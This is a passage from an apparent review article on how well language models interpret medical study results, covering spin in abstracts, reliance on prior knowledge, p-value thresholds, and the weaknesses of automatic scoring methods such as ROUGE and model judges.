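| Time to progression | A "was as effective as" B; medians of 5.4 and 3.4 months; hazard ratio 0.92, interval 0.74 to 1.14, p = 0.43 | A "was not more effective than" B; same figures |
| Time to treatment failure | Not mentioned | Medians of 4.6 and 3.3 months; p = 0.69 |
| Deaths | Not mentioned | 35.4% with A, 33.5% with B |
| Clinical benefit (tumour shrank or stayed stable for 24 weeks) | 42.2% with A, 36.1% with B; p = 0.26 | Left out |
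| Duration of response | Medians of 19.0 and 10.8 months in patients who responded; ratio of 1.35 across all patients, p < 0.01 | Only the ratio of 1.35 |
| Conclusion | A "was at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it, and is an additional treatment option | A "was not more effective" |

A hazard ratio compares the rates at which patients' disease progresses, so 0.92 means the rate was 8% lower with treatment A than with B. The interval runs from 26% lower to 14% higher. This is fair evidence that A is not much worse than B, but "at least as effective" is too strong, because A could still be somewhat worse. The rewritten conclusion, "not more effective", errs in the other direction because it suggests that A has no advantage, although the data are compatible with a sizeable one.

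The rewritten abstract also changes the evidence, adding two outcomes that don't favour treatment A and removing two figures that favour it. A model that used only the numbers should therefore rate A somewhat lower after the rewrite. A high rating would also not be a mistake given the wording of the question, because anastrozole was an established drug and a treatment about as good could well benefit patients.

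The difference is clearer in another pair of passages that Yun and colleagues print, about adding a new technique to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The version with spin reports how often doctors correctly found precancerous changes in women with mildly abnormal test results: 14.4% with the technique and 11.4% without it (one-sided p = 0.035; the usual two-sided value would be about 0.07). The rewritten version gives the rates for all the women, 21.8% and 19.9% (p = 0.143). GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after the first version and 3 after the second, though some of that drop is a reasonable response to weaker numbers.

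The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of wording and the choice of which results to report, and spin usually involves both. The experts rated the same pairs, so their shift of 0.71 serves as a baseline, and the models' average shift was nearly five times as large. But models may spread their scores more widely over the 0-to-10 scale than people do, which would enlarge the gap even if spin swayed them no more than it swayed the experts. Yun and colleagues don't adjust for this.

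### Prompts that reduced the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of making the models less susceptible to spin. They told the model whether the abstract contained spin, gave it its own earlier judgement of whether it did, or had it detect spin and rate the treatment in a single answer. The table shows how much higher the models rated the benefit when the abstract contained spin. Experts rated it 0.71 higher.

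| Model | No mention of spin | Correct label given | Model's own label given | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

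Asking models to detect spin before rating the treatment worked best on average, and brought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet close to the experts. It even helped models that were poor at detecting spin. However, all three prompts also told the model to be more sceptical of an abstract with spin. A model could follow that instruction by taking a few points off whenever it had said there was spin, without looking at the results again. AlpaCare 7B even rated treatments lower when the abstract contained spin than when it didn't. To test for this, researchers could tell a model that an abstract without spin contains it, and see whether the rating falls just as much.

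### Spin in plain-language summaries

In the third task, the models explained each abstract in language a ten-year-old could follow. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were 2.47 points higher for summaries of abstracts with spin, GPT-4o Mini's were 3.59 higher and OpenBioLLM 70B's were 4.32 higher. The differences were almost the same when the models read the original abstracts (2.50, 3.57 and 4.40). The summaries evidently kept most of the spin but did not clearly add to it.

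In one example, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised two versions of an abstract about a drug for children with leukaemia. Its summary of the version with spin correctly stated that the drug did not change how long the children lived, but added that girls who took it did better than boys and that using it "was a good thing for survival". Its summary of the rewritten version stated simply that the drug was no better than the regular medicine. A faithful summary of a misleading abstract will usually mislead, so this result reflects the source as much as the model. It is more worrying for conclusion writing, where the model is supposed to work out what the results mean. No lay readers took part, so it is unclear how far the summaries would mislead a patient.

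### Repeats and newer models

Yun and colleagues repeated the experiment on 150 abstracts with spin from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin. The models' average accuracy at detecting spin fell to 60%, and the difference in their benefit ratings fell to 1.99 points. Giving a model the correct label still reduced this difference, to 1.05 points, but giving it its own label no longer did (2.00). Yun and colleagues suggest that the effects were smaller because a model had done the rewriting. It may have left in some of the spin, which would make the pairs more alike. The repeat makes it less likely that the effect is specific to cancer trials, but it has no human ratings for comparison.

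All 22 models have been superseded, and nobody appears to have repeated the rating task on newer ones. The nearest evidence comes from different tasks. In Koechli and colleagues' study, GPT-o1 could disregard ten misleading conclusions once it had the whole abstract, at least when the question was as specific as whether a trial had met its primary end point. The authors' tone could matter more when the question is about benefit in general.

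Two of those ten conclusions contained no spin. They stated which treatment had done better but not that it was the standard one. GPT-o1 seems to have assumed, from what trials usually report, that it was the new treatment.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) gave a model different parts of the same papers. In some fields, the model interpreted the main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. Discussions contain more caveats as well as softer wording, so the model may have been responding to the caveats and not just the wording. The test covered only one model and one publisher's journals.

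The wording of a user's question can have a similar effect. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), models' answers agreed with the medical evidence less often when the patient's question was framed than when it was neutral. This held for technical and plain language. The trials don't change with the question, so a model that relied only on them would have given the same answer however the question was worded.

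Detecting spin may also be harder than the best scores suggest. Ajdovec and colleagues tested one component of it, deciding whether the outcome reported in a paper matches the one its researchers had planned. Three small open models, voting together, were right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but a model that always answered "different" would have been right for about 79%. Older specialised models, trained on labelled examples, did better than the vote. The small models sometimes failed because they lacked vocabulary. For example, they didn't recognise HbA1c as a measure of blood sugar control.

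### Rating the strength of evidence

A more favourable result comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026). The researchers chose 24 papers relevant to the disputed question of whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts and four models assessed each paper with a long questionnaire, whose section on evidence ended with a rating of its strength from 1 to 5.

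Most of the models' ratings matched the experts' consensus or were one level away. GPT-5 was slightly stricter than the experts, mostly giving ratings of 2 or below, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were slightly more lenient. The researchers describe the differences as not significant, although their overall test across the groups gave p = 0.0197. In 30 repeats on two papers, about 92% of GPT-5's answers to a subset of the questions were the same.

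Experts typically judged that the papers met between 0 and 4 of ten criteria for identifying a cancer-causing microbe. The two Gemini models were much more lenient. They gave scores of 8 and 10 to a paper that only compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, apparently counting indirect support as proof.

These results conflict with the spin experiment less directly than they appear to. The models were newer, ran at their highest reasoning setting and read full papers. Before rating a paper, they also had to answer questions about its sample, statistics and limitations, which may have helped in the same way as asking a model to detect spin first. The researchers also did not vary the wording. The experts and the models read the same text, so if its framing swayed both groups, they would have agreed more.

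The models were much worse at noticing problems unprompted. A human assessor had found 13 contradictions within the papers. GPT-5 identified only one of them from the full texts, but found 12 when given just the relevant passages. The researchers attribute the earlier failures to the length of the papers, but isolating a passage also shows the model where to look. GPT-5 could usually recognise a contradiction with that help, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognise spin when asked about it, but a model writing a conclusion has to notice such problems without being prompted.

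### Prior knowledge against the supplied evidence

A model that relies on recall should draw the wrong conclusion when a study finds something unexpected. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *New Paradigm for Evaluating Scholar Summaries*, found signs of this in GPT-3.5 when they had several models write abstracts for 100 papers, half of them biomedical, and compared these with the originals. When a paper's conclusion differed from established knowledge, GPT-3.5 often gave the conventional view instead. Wang and colleagues observed this in case studies and don't report how often it happened.

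One of their examples concerns a type of scan that doctors widely use to monitor cancer. The researchers tested whether the scan could show if a drug called enzastaurin was working against tumours in mice. They concluded that the scan's results did not correlate with direct measurements of the tumours. But one generated abstract stated that the scan could accurately characterise the drug's effect. The model may have recalled that such scans are generally useful, or it may have copied the idea from an introduction that presented them as promising. This example cannot distinguish recall from copying, but a test using an altered paper about an invented scan could.

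*Faithfulness vs. Safety* is a much larger test with newer models. The researchers took 203 questions about whether one treatment led to a higher, lower or similar outcome compared with another, along with the trials needed to answer them. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word such as "blirbex", or with the name of an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several sizes of Llama, answered the questions with and without the trials, and could also answer "uncertain".

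When the models weren't shown the trials, they chose "uncertain" more often for treatments with invented names, such as "blirbex", than for treatments with real names. When they were shown the trials, they gave nearly the same answers whichever name was used. They had nothing to recall about "blirbex", so they must have used the text they received.

The models were almost as willing to accept absurd treatments as real ones. Even when the instructions encouraged scepticism, they answered "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often, on average, for the replacement treatments than for the real ones. Neither larger models nor models trained to reason did clearly better. One model did object that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability. Another reinterpreted a SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material.

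This experiment can distinguish using the supplied evidence from recalling it, but it can't show whether a model weighs that evidence or copies the stated conclusion. The researchers changed only the treatment's name, so the trial reports still included their original conclusions. A model could answer correctly by finding the sentence that says "blirbex" significantly lowered blood pressure. Combining invented names with the kind of rewrite Boutron and colleagues made would test for both recall and copying, provided the rewrite kept every number.

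Models also seem to struggle when documents disagree. *HealthContradict* (2025) gave models a correct document on a health question, an incorrect one, or both. The correct document raised the accuracy of Meditron3-8B, a small medical model, by 8.7 points to 91.1%, compared with no document. Every model did worst with only the incorrect document. With both, all the models did worse than when they relied on their own knowledge. One biomedical model scored 5.9 points higher when the correct document came second, although the order doesn't affect which document is right.

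Different tasks may explain why GPT-3.5 kept to convention while newer models accepted almost anything. Wang and colleagues asked for a summary of a whole paper, in which the unexpected finding could be a small part. The questions in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* were about one comparison, which the trials had tested directly. A model may follow the evidence when a question points to it, but otherwise return to the conventional view.

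Using prior knowledge is sometimes reasonable. A sensible doctor would want stronger evidence for a surprising result than for an expected one, and would reject a trial in which a SIM card cured patients. But when a model has only one abstract to work from, prior knowledge should make it more cautious about an unexpected result, not change the result it reports.

### The significance threshold

A model that ignores both wording and prior findings can still misjudge the evidence if it treats p = 0.05 as the line between an effect and no effect. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) tested twelve versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for this error. It asked each question 100 times at each of ten p-values, including pairs just below and just above 0.05 and 0.10.

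One question described an experiment in which cancer patients in one group lived 8.2 months on average and those in another lived 7.5 months. The models had to choose the best summary of the results. Most did reasonably well when the question made explicit that the options concerned only the patients in the study, among whom the first group lived longer on average whatever the p-value. They did considerably worse without that reminder. Claude 3 Sonnet answered in 1,566 of about 3,000 trials that the groups' averages were no different, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 770.

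Another question concerned two drugs, with recovery rates of 52% and 44%. The models had to say whether a new patient would be more likely to recover with the first drug. If nothing else is known about the drugs, a standard calculation gives the probability that the first one is better:

P(first drug is better) = 1 − p/2

At p = 0.049 this is 97.55%, and at p = 0.051 it is 97.45%. The evidence is practically identical, yet every version of ChatGPT changed its answers at the threshold, and nearly all the other models did so under at least some versions of the instructions. A cautious reader might reasonably say that the trial can't settle which drug is better, but they would have equal reason to say so at either p-value.

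Some models did better when McShane and colleagues asked them which drug they would advise doctors to prescribe. GPT-4 and GPT-4o Mini, for example, answered this question well although they had failed the one about a new patient. They made a sensible decision from the same numbers they had interpreted poorly.

The American Statistical Association warns against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Adding its guidance did not help and may have made the error worse. McShane and colleagues suggest that the guidance drew more attention to p-values. When they removed the p-value, GPT-4o's response still included the objection that the study did not mention whether the difference was statistically significant.

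These models have also been replaced by newer ones. McShane and colleagues also tested one early reasoning model, o3-mini, which made the same error at 0.05 on both drug questions. On the survival question, it did worse than every version of ChatGPT except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A rewording test would miss a model's rigid use of the threshold, because such a model will give the same answer however the results are worded. To detect this fault, researchers would have to change the p-value slightly and see whether the conclusion changes. Scoring the model against the rewritten breast cancer abstract would also reward the mistake, because that abstract turns p = 0.43 into "not more effective".

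## Can current scoring recognise a sound conclusion?

A conclusion is sound if the study's evidence supports it. Most scoring methods compare a model's conclusion with the authors' published one, without checking either against that evidence.

### Word overlap

The oldest methods count shared words. For single words, the usual form of ROUGE is:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference)

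ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between.

The walnut review that Li and colleagues reproduce, for example, has a 14-word conclusion: "Walnut intake may increase leptin and adiponectin levels but does not improve glycemic ..." GPT-5.4's conclusion has 67 words, and the two share eight if "increase" and "increasing" count as the same word. ROUGE-1 is therefore 16/81, or 0.198. ROUGE-2 is zero, partly because the model named the two hormones in the opposite order.

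Deleting "not" from the authors' sentence would make its claim about blood sugar false, but it would still have a ROUGE score of 26/27, or 0.96. Cutting GPT-5.4's conclusion after its first sentence would raise its score from 0.20 to 0.29. The cut would improve the conclusion by removing a health benefit that the abstract doesn't support, but the score would rise only because the text is shorter.

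BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, measures how much of the output appears in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its word pairs, and so on up to runs of four words. BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. If any of the four shares is zero, the whole score is zero, so software usually substitutes a small value. The walnut conclusion scored 0.004, and none of the 15 models averaged more than 0.05. A finding can be worded more freely than a translation, which has to follow its source closely.

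### Embeddings and perplexity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Embeddings can capture that walnut "intake" and walnut "consumption" mean the same thing, which ROUGE cannot. However, two texts about the same subject tend to have similar vectors even if they disagree. For example, "walnuts improve blood sugar" and "walnuts do not improve blood sugar" may have similar vectors although they contradict each other.

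Li and colleagues also report perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to another language model, here GPT-2. If GPT-2 gave every word in a text a probability of 1 in 40, the text's perplexity would be 40. The measure doesn't use the reference. The study authors' own conclusions had an average perplexity of 70.3, higher than that of any of the 15 models, so treating low perplexity as a sign of quality would rank the authors last. Li and colleagues use it only as a rough check on fluency.

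The table compares these measures with the model judge's score for meaning. Higher is better in every column except perplexity.

| Model | Judge's score for meaning | Embedding similarity | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 34.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 69.8 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.5 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 47.1 |
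| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.2 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 29.9 |

GPT-5.4 scores highest with the judge, Gemma-2-9B on embeddings and DeepSeek-V3.2 on ROUGE. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the shortest conclusions, which may be why it did well on ROUGE. Llama-3.2-1B has by far the lowest judge score, but it beats Kimi-K2 on ROUGE-1 and comes within 0.01 of Gemini 3.1 Pro on embeddings.

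Li and colleagues infer that the measures capture different aspects of a conclusion and recommend reading them together. That is reasonable, but measures can also disagree because some of them are poor. Experts would need to rate the same outputs to show which measures to trust, and the study has no expert ratings.

DeepSeek-R1's very long outputs probably included its reasoning as well as its answer. Its word overlap and embedding similarity dropped sharply, but its score for meaning was only half a point below DeepSeek-V3.2's. The judge's score apparently depended mostly on the conclusion, wherever it appeared in the text. This leniency is useful for testing whether a model can reach the conclusion at all, but a model that discusses several possible conclusions is also more likely to include one that matches.

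### Model judges

A model judge can recognise a paraphrase and detect a missing "not", so it should work better than counting shared words, but its scores are still hard to interpret.

The judge's scores may be much coarser than a scale from 0 to 100 implies. Li and colleagues print ten of GPT-5.4's conclusions with their scores. Although the judge could use decimals, it gave exactly 88 for meaning to all five conclusions from the strong subject categories and exactly 62 to all five from the weak ones. These ten examples may not be typical. But if the judge gave only those two scores, GPT-5.4's average of 73.2 would mean that 43% of its conclusions scored 88, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 71.9 would mean that 38% did. The gap between the two leading models would then come from about five abstracts in every hundred.

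Gaps of this size matter because the models are so close together. Thirteen of the 15 scored between 68.9 and 73.2 for meaning. Changing the judge made a much larger difference. Li and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rescore the conclusions of three models, including its own. These are the two judges' scores for GPT-5.4:

| Score | Judge: GPT-5.4-mini | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 73.2 | 84.3 |
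| Style similarity | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Non-contradiction | 84.6 | 97.5 |
| Numeric consistency | 88.2 | 98.2 |
| Formality similarity | 89.8 | 92.5 |

One judge scored the conclusions 15 points short of perfect agreement on non-contradiction, while the other scored the same conclusions 2.5 points short. A non-contradiction score of 85 therefore means little without the name of the judge, and researchers can't compare scores from studies that used different judges.

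The ranking was steadier, with GPT-5.4 first on all five scores under both judges. Its lead is therefore less likely to be due only to the first judge, another OpenAI model, favouring its style. The two Gemini models changed places on some scores. On style, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash when GPT-5.4-mini was the judge, but 1.6 points behind when Gemini 3 Flash judged. Gemini 3 Flash may have favoured its own writing, though one small reversal is weak evidence of that.

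Two judges can also agree on a ranking because they both miss the same things. Neither judge saw the abstracts, so neither could check the evidence.

### An unsupported claim that scored well

GPT-5.4's walnut conclusion scored 88 for meaning and 96 for non-contradiction, despite its unsupported suggestion that walnuts "may contribute to obesity and cardiometabolic management". *Walnut intake may increase circulating adiponectin and leptin levels* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reports results only for two hormones and measures of blood sugar control. It mentions obesity and cardiometabolic disorders only in the background, where it describes walnuts as a dietary tool for managing them. GPT-5.4 seems to have presented the study's motivation as one of its findings. The paper's conclusion doesn't mention obesity, so it doesn't contradict the addition.

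Later evidence gives the claim little support. *Effects of Walnut (Juglans regia L.) Consumption on Glycemic and Anthropometric Indices*, a 2026 analysis of 48 randomised trials, found no significant overall effect on weight, body mass index or waist size. Weight did fall in the subgroup of people with obesity, so the claim could turn out to be partly right, but it still would not follow from Yang and colleagues' abstract.

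### A supported claim that scored badly

The insecticide example has the opposite problem. *Insecticide use and breast cancer risk among farmers' wives* (Engel, Werder and colleagues, 2017) reported on 30,594 women followed for an average of 14.7 years, of whom 1,081 developed breast cancer during that time. Women who had ever used insecticides had no higher risk overall, but risk was higher among those who had used the organophosphate insecticides chlorpyrifos (hazard ratio 1.4, 95% interval 1.0 to 2.0) or terbufos (1.5, 1.0 to 2.1).

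The paper's conclusion leaves out the overall null result. It begins with the higher risk from "several organophosphate insecticides" and then notes that the results for the women's own use and their husbands' use did not match well. GPT-5.4's conclusion begins with the null result and then names chlorpyrifos and terbufos. The judge gave it 62 for meaning and 58 for non-contradiction.

The two conclusions do not conflict. Two insecticides can be associated with cancer even if insecticide use overall is not, especially if many women used other insecticides. A judge that hasn't read the abstract can easily mistake "overall insecticide use was not associated" for a denial of the paper's main claim. That is probably what happened here, but we can't be sure because the prompt didn't allow the judge to explain its scores.

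GPT-5.4's order is also a natural way to report the study. *Occupational Chemical Exposure and Breast Cancer Risk According to Hormone Receptor Status*, a later systematic review, likewise gives the overall finding first and the two organophosphates second.

The model's conclusion does have faults. It leaves out the poor match between the results for wives and husbands, which the authors included. It also ends by suggesting that certain insecticides "may contribute to" breast cancer, which is a hedged causal claim based on an association. These faults would justify marking it down for coverage or caution, but not for contradiction.

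### When the published conclusion is the problem

If a study's authors overstated a finding, a model that also overstates it will match their conclusion better than a more careful model will. This could decide which model ranks first. In the count of causal language described earlier, 31% of conclusions from observational studies contained a causal claim. If a careful model lost five points for meaning on each of those, its average on observational studies would fall by about 1.6 points, which is more than the 1.4-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is only an illustration, because some of those causal claims are justified and nobody has measured the real penalty.

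Authors can also be too cautious. A model would have had statistical grounds for leaving out the walnut reviewers' "may", but could still have lost marks for it.

Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's scores for meaning and style were slightly higher in more prestigious journals, while non-contradiction showed no significant trend. Stricter editing of conclusions might explain the higher scores, but prestige is only a loose guide to how strictly a journal edits, and better-written abstracts could produce the same pattern.

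The problem would worsen if developers trained models to maximise these scores, because a model could raise its scores by learning to overstate as often as authors do.

### When the model has seen the answer

The median publication year in Li and colleagues' collection is 2018, so the models they tested had probably seen many of the abstracts, including the conclusions, in training. A model can reproduce a memorised finding without weighing the results, and none of the scores would reveal this.

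GPT-5.4 probably did not copy whole conclusions from memory, since its average ROUGE-2 was only 0.10, meaning that its conclusions shared few word pairs with the published ones. But a model can learn a study's finding from its training data without memorising the wording, and it may not need to have seen the abstract. The full title of Yang and colleagues' paper is almost identical to the paper's conclusion, and it appears in the reference list of any later paper that cites it.

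In an early experiment, language models often wrote conclusions consistent with a paper's own without being given its results. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, asked ChatGPT to write abstracts for 60 papers on spine surgery, giving it only each paper's title, journal name and a link. Of its 60 conclusions, 39 were consistent with the published ones, as were 36 of 54 from Google's Bard and 42 of 60 from the newer GPT-4.

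A title often reveals the result, and a guess that the treatment worked will often be right. Kim and colleagues tried to choose papers that were unlikely to be in ChatGPT's training data. But the sample sizes it generated correlated very strongly with the real ones (r = 0.955), which is hard to explain as guesswork. Some titles may have included the number of patients, a few very large studies may have dominated the correlation, or some of the papers may have been in the training data.

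Whatever the explanation, agreement with 65% of conclusions was possible without any results. Li and colleagues report no comparable baseline for their models. Jung and colleagues reduce the problem in SciConBench, their benchmark of systematic reviews, by testing models only on reviews newer than the models' training data.

### Scoring one fact at a time

Jung and colleagues also use a more informative scoring method, which splits each conclusion into atomic facts, statements that each contain a single piece of information. GPT-5.1 divides the sentences into facts and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the treatment. A cheaper model fills in missing details, then removes irrelevant and repeated facts. Two doctors checked 469 of the resulting facts and found that 96.4% were faithful to the original sentence.

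A judge labels each fact in the model's conclusion as supported by the review, contradicted by it or neither. Factual precision is then:

precision = (supported facts / all facts) × (1 − contradicted facts / all facts)

Suppose a conclusion contains ten facts. The review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't address three. The conclusion's precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the review had not addressed the contradicted fact, precision would have been 0.60.

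Recall measures coverage. It is the share of the facts in the authors' conclusion that the model's conclusion also contains. If the authors stated five facts and the model covered three, recall is 0.6. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is 2 × 0.54 × 0.6 / 1.14, or about 0.57.

To score precision, the judge checks the facts against the whole review, not just its conclusion, so a correct finding can count as supported even if the authors left it out of their conclusion. The method can be tried by hand on GPT-5.4's two conclusions, using the abstracts as the evidence and ignoring calls for further research.

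| | Walnuts | Insecticides |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Judge's score for meaning | 88 | 62 |
| Judge's score for non-contradiction | 96 | 58 |
| Facts that the abstract supports | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Authors' facts that the model covered | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

In the walnut conclusion, the unsupported facts are that the hormone changes are favourable and that walnuts may help with obesity and with cardiometabolic health. In the insecticide conclusion, the unsupported fact is that certain products may contribute to cancer. Another reader might divide the sentences into facts differently, but the insecticide conclusion would probably still have the higher precision, even though the judge ranked the walnut conclusion higher.

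F1, however, ranks the walnut conclusion first again, because recall still depends on what the authors chose to include. A researcher judging whether a conclusion is sound should therefore look mainly at precision and treat recall as a measure of agreement with the authors. Precision alone isn't enough, though, since a model could score perfectly by stating one safe fact.

The formula also gives every fact equal weight. A conclusion with nine correct details and a reversed main finding would have a precision of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although it would mislead anyone who acted on it. Weighting the facts by importance would help, but experts would have to agree on the weights.

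### How well experts and the judge agree

Jung and colleagues had two doctors label 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall, with a third doctor settling disagreements. They compared the doctors' labels with those of GPT-5.4-mini, the model Li and colleagues used as their main judge. The table below gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

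| | Precision: same label | Precision: kappa | Recall: same label | Recall: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 69.1% | 0.52 | 83.2% | 0.66 |
| Expert and judge, on average | 69.5% | 0.51 | 85.4% | 0.70 |

The judge agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, which is good evidence for using it in their place. But the doctors disagreed with each other about three in ten of the precision labels, which limits what the scores can mean. Recall is easier to judge, probably because it requires comparing two short texts, whereas precision requires understanding a long review.

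The judge may do a little worse on new facts, because Jung and colleagues tried several models, prompts and settings and chose the combination that did best on these facts. Only 19 of the 129 precision facts were contradictions, which is too few to show how reliably the judge catches the most serious errors.

They also checked the whole procedure by scoring the published conclusions as if a model had written them. The average F1 was 0.95. A perfect method would give 1, so errors in splitting and judging facts appear to lower the score by about 0.05, at least when the wording is identical. Li and colleagues report no similar check. Scoring a sample of published conclusions against themselves would show whether their judge gives 100 to identical texts, and scoring careful rewrites would show how much it deducts for changes in wording that keep the meaning.

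### Scoring a claim against its own paper

Another approach needs no reference conclusion. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores how far a claim in a paper's abstract or introduction goes beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper, from 0 for a well-stated claim to 1 for a clearly overstated one. The system first finds the relevant passages, tables and figures, then gives the claim a score and a short justification. Because the score doesn't depend on the authors being right, the system can flag their overstatements as readily as a model's.

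James and colleagues built their dataset from 10,641 claims in 872 machine-learning papers. Eight models scored the claims, first from the paper alone and then with its peer reviews. Seeing the reviews made the models slightly stricter, by 0.028 on average. The researchers then trained smaller models to predict the average score. Training raised one model's agreement with those averages from 0.32 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while GPT-5-mini reached 0.49 without this training.

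One demonstration used several versions of a claim about how a language model's internal representations of sentences move during training, all based on the same evidence. A version that began "we formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A version that called the movement "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1.

The demonstration shows that the system responds to wording, but a system that only detected the word "prove" would have passed too. The more important test, which James and colleagues don't report, is to keep the claim the same and change the evidence. "The drug reduces deaths" should receive a low score when the evidence is a large randomised trial and a high score when it is a survey.

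The human check was also small. Two evaluators with PhD-level expertise rated 30 claims, and agreement between the system and their ratings was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The system learned from machine-learning papers, but judging a medical conclusion requires other knowledge, such as how to interpret a confidence interval or a missing control group. It would need new training data before anyone could use it on medical abstracts. Even then, researchers would have to combine it with a measure of coverage, because a conclusion can avoid overstatement by claiming almost nothing.

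### Human readers

Experts who read the full paper can check a conclusion directly, as they did in a few early studies. *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (2023) used a tool based on GPT-3.5 to write abstracts for 30 papers in basic biology and psychiatry from their full texts. Eight experts found wrong conclusions in three of the 30 abstracts. An earlier study of psychiatry papers, cited there, found wrong conclusions in six of 20.

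These rates are mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3.5 is long out of date. They are also imprecise, as three errors in 30 could plausibly reflect a true rate from 2% to 27%. The experts checked the conclusions only after learning which abstracts the model had written, which may have made them stricter.

Newer models write abstracts that are much harder to tell from human ones, but the latest study didn't test whether their conclusions were correct. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write abstracts for 15 urology papers from the papers' text. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read these 45 abstracts and the 15 published ones without knowing who had written them. They guessed whether a human had written each abstract and rated its quality and credibility from 1 to 5.

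Average credibility ratings were almost the same for all four sources, from 3.28 for GPT-5.5 to 3.42 for Claude. Only GPT-5.5 scored significantly below the human authors for quality, at 3.21 against 3.52. Its abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as the others, which may have made them tiring to read.

The urologists hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on authorship was −0.009, no better than chance. Hack and colleagues measured agreement on the ratings with a correlation that would be 1 if the ratings depended only on the abstract and 0 if they didn't depend on it. This correlation was 0.250 for quality and 0.057 for credibility. Both figures are for the average of all eight reviewers' ratings, which is more reliable than one reviewer's rating. For a single reviewer, the figure for quality works out at about 0.04.

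The correlation may be low partly because the abstracts were all fairly good, which left few real differences to detect. The urologists had no access to the papers, so they could judge only how credible an abstract seemed. Their ratings can't show whether the models' conclusions were sound, and a study that relied on one such reader per abstract would mostly measure that reader's taste.

The doctors in Jung and colleagues' study agreed far better, probably because they had the source and answered a narrow question about one fact at a time. That kind of checking takes about six minutes per fact. At that rate, one expert would need 400 hours to check 500 conclusions with eight facts each, though facts from a short abstract should be quicker to check than facts from a long review. A practical compromise would be to give a model judge both the abstract and the conclusion, have it label every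 fact, and have experts check a few hundred of its labels, including plenty of contradictions.

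## Does the ability extend from one study to many?

Language models have done poorly on two tests of drawing conclusions from the evidence in systematic reviews, but the number of studies does not seem to be the main difficulty. The models more often misjudge how far to trust the evidence as a whole. Some systems already match or beat human reviewers at other parts of a review, such as finding studies and extracting their results.

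### Combining results that disagree

Reviewers can't draw a conclusion from several studies just by counting how many found an effect. Small trials often miss a real effect, so several non-significant results can be significant when combined. Where the studies measured the same thing, reviewers usually take a weighted average of their results, called a meta-analysis.

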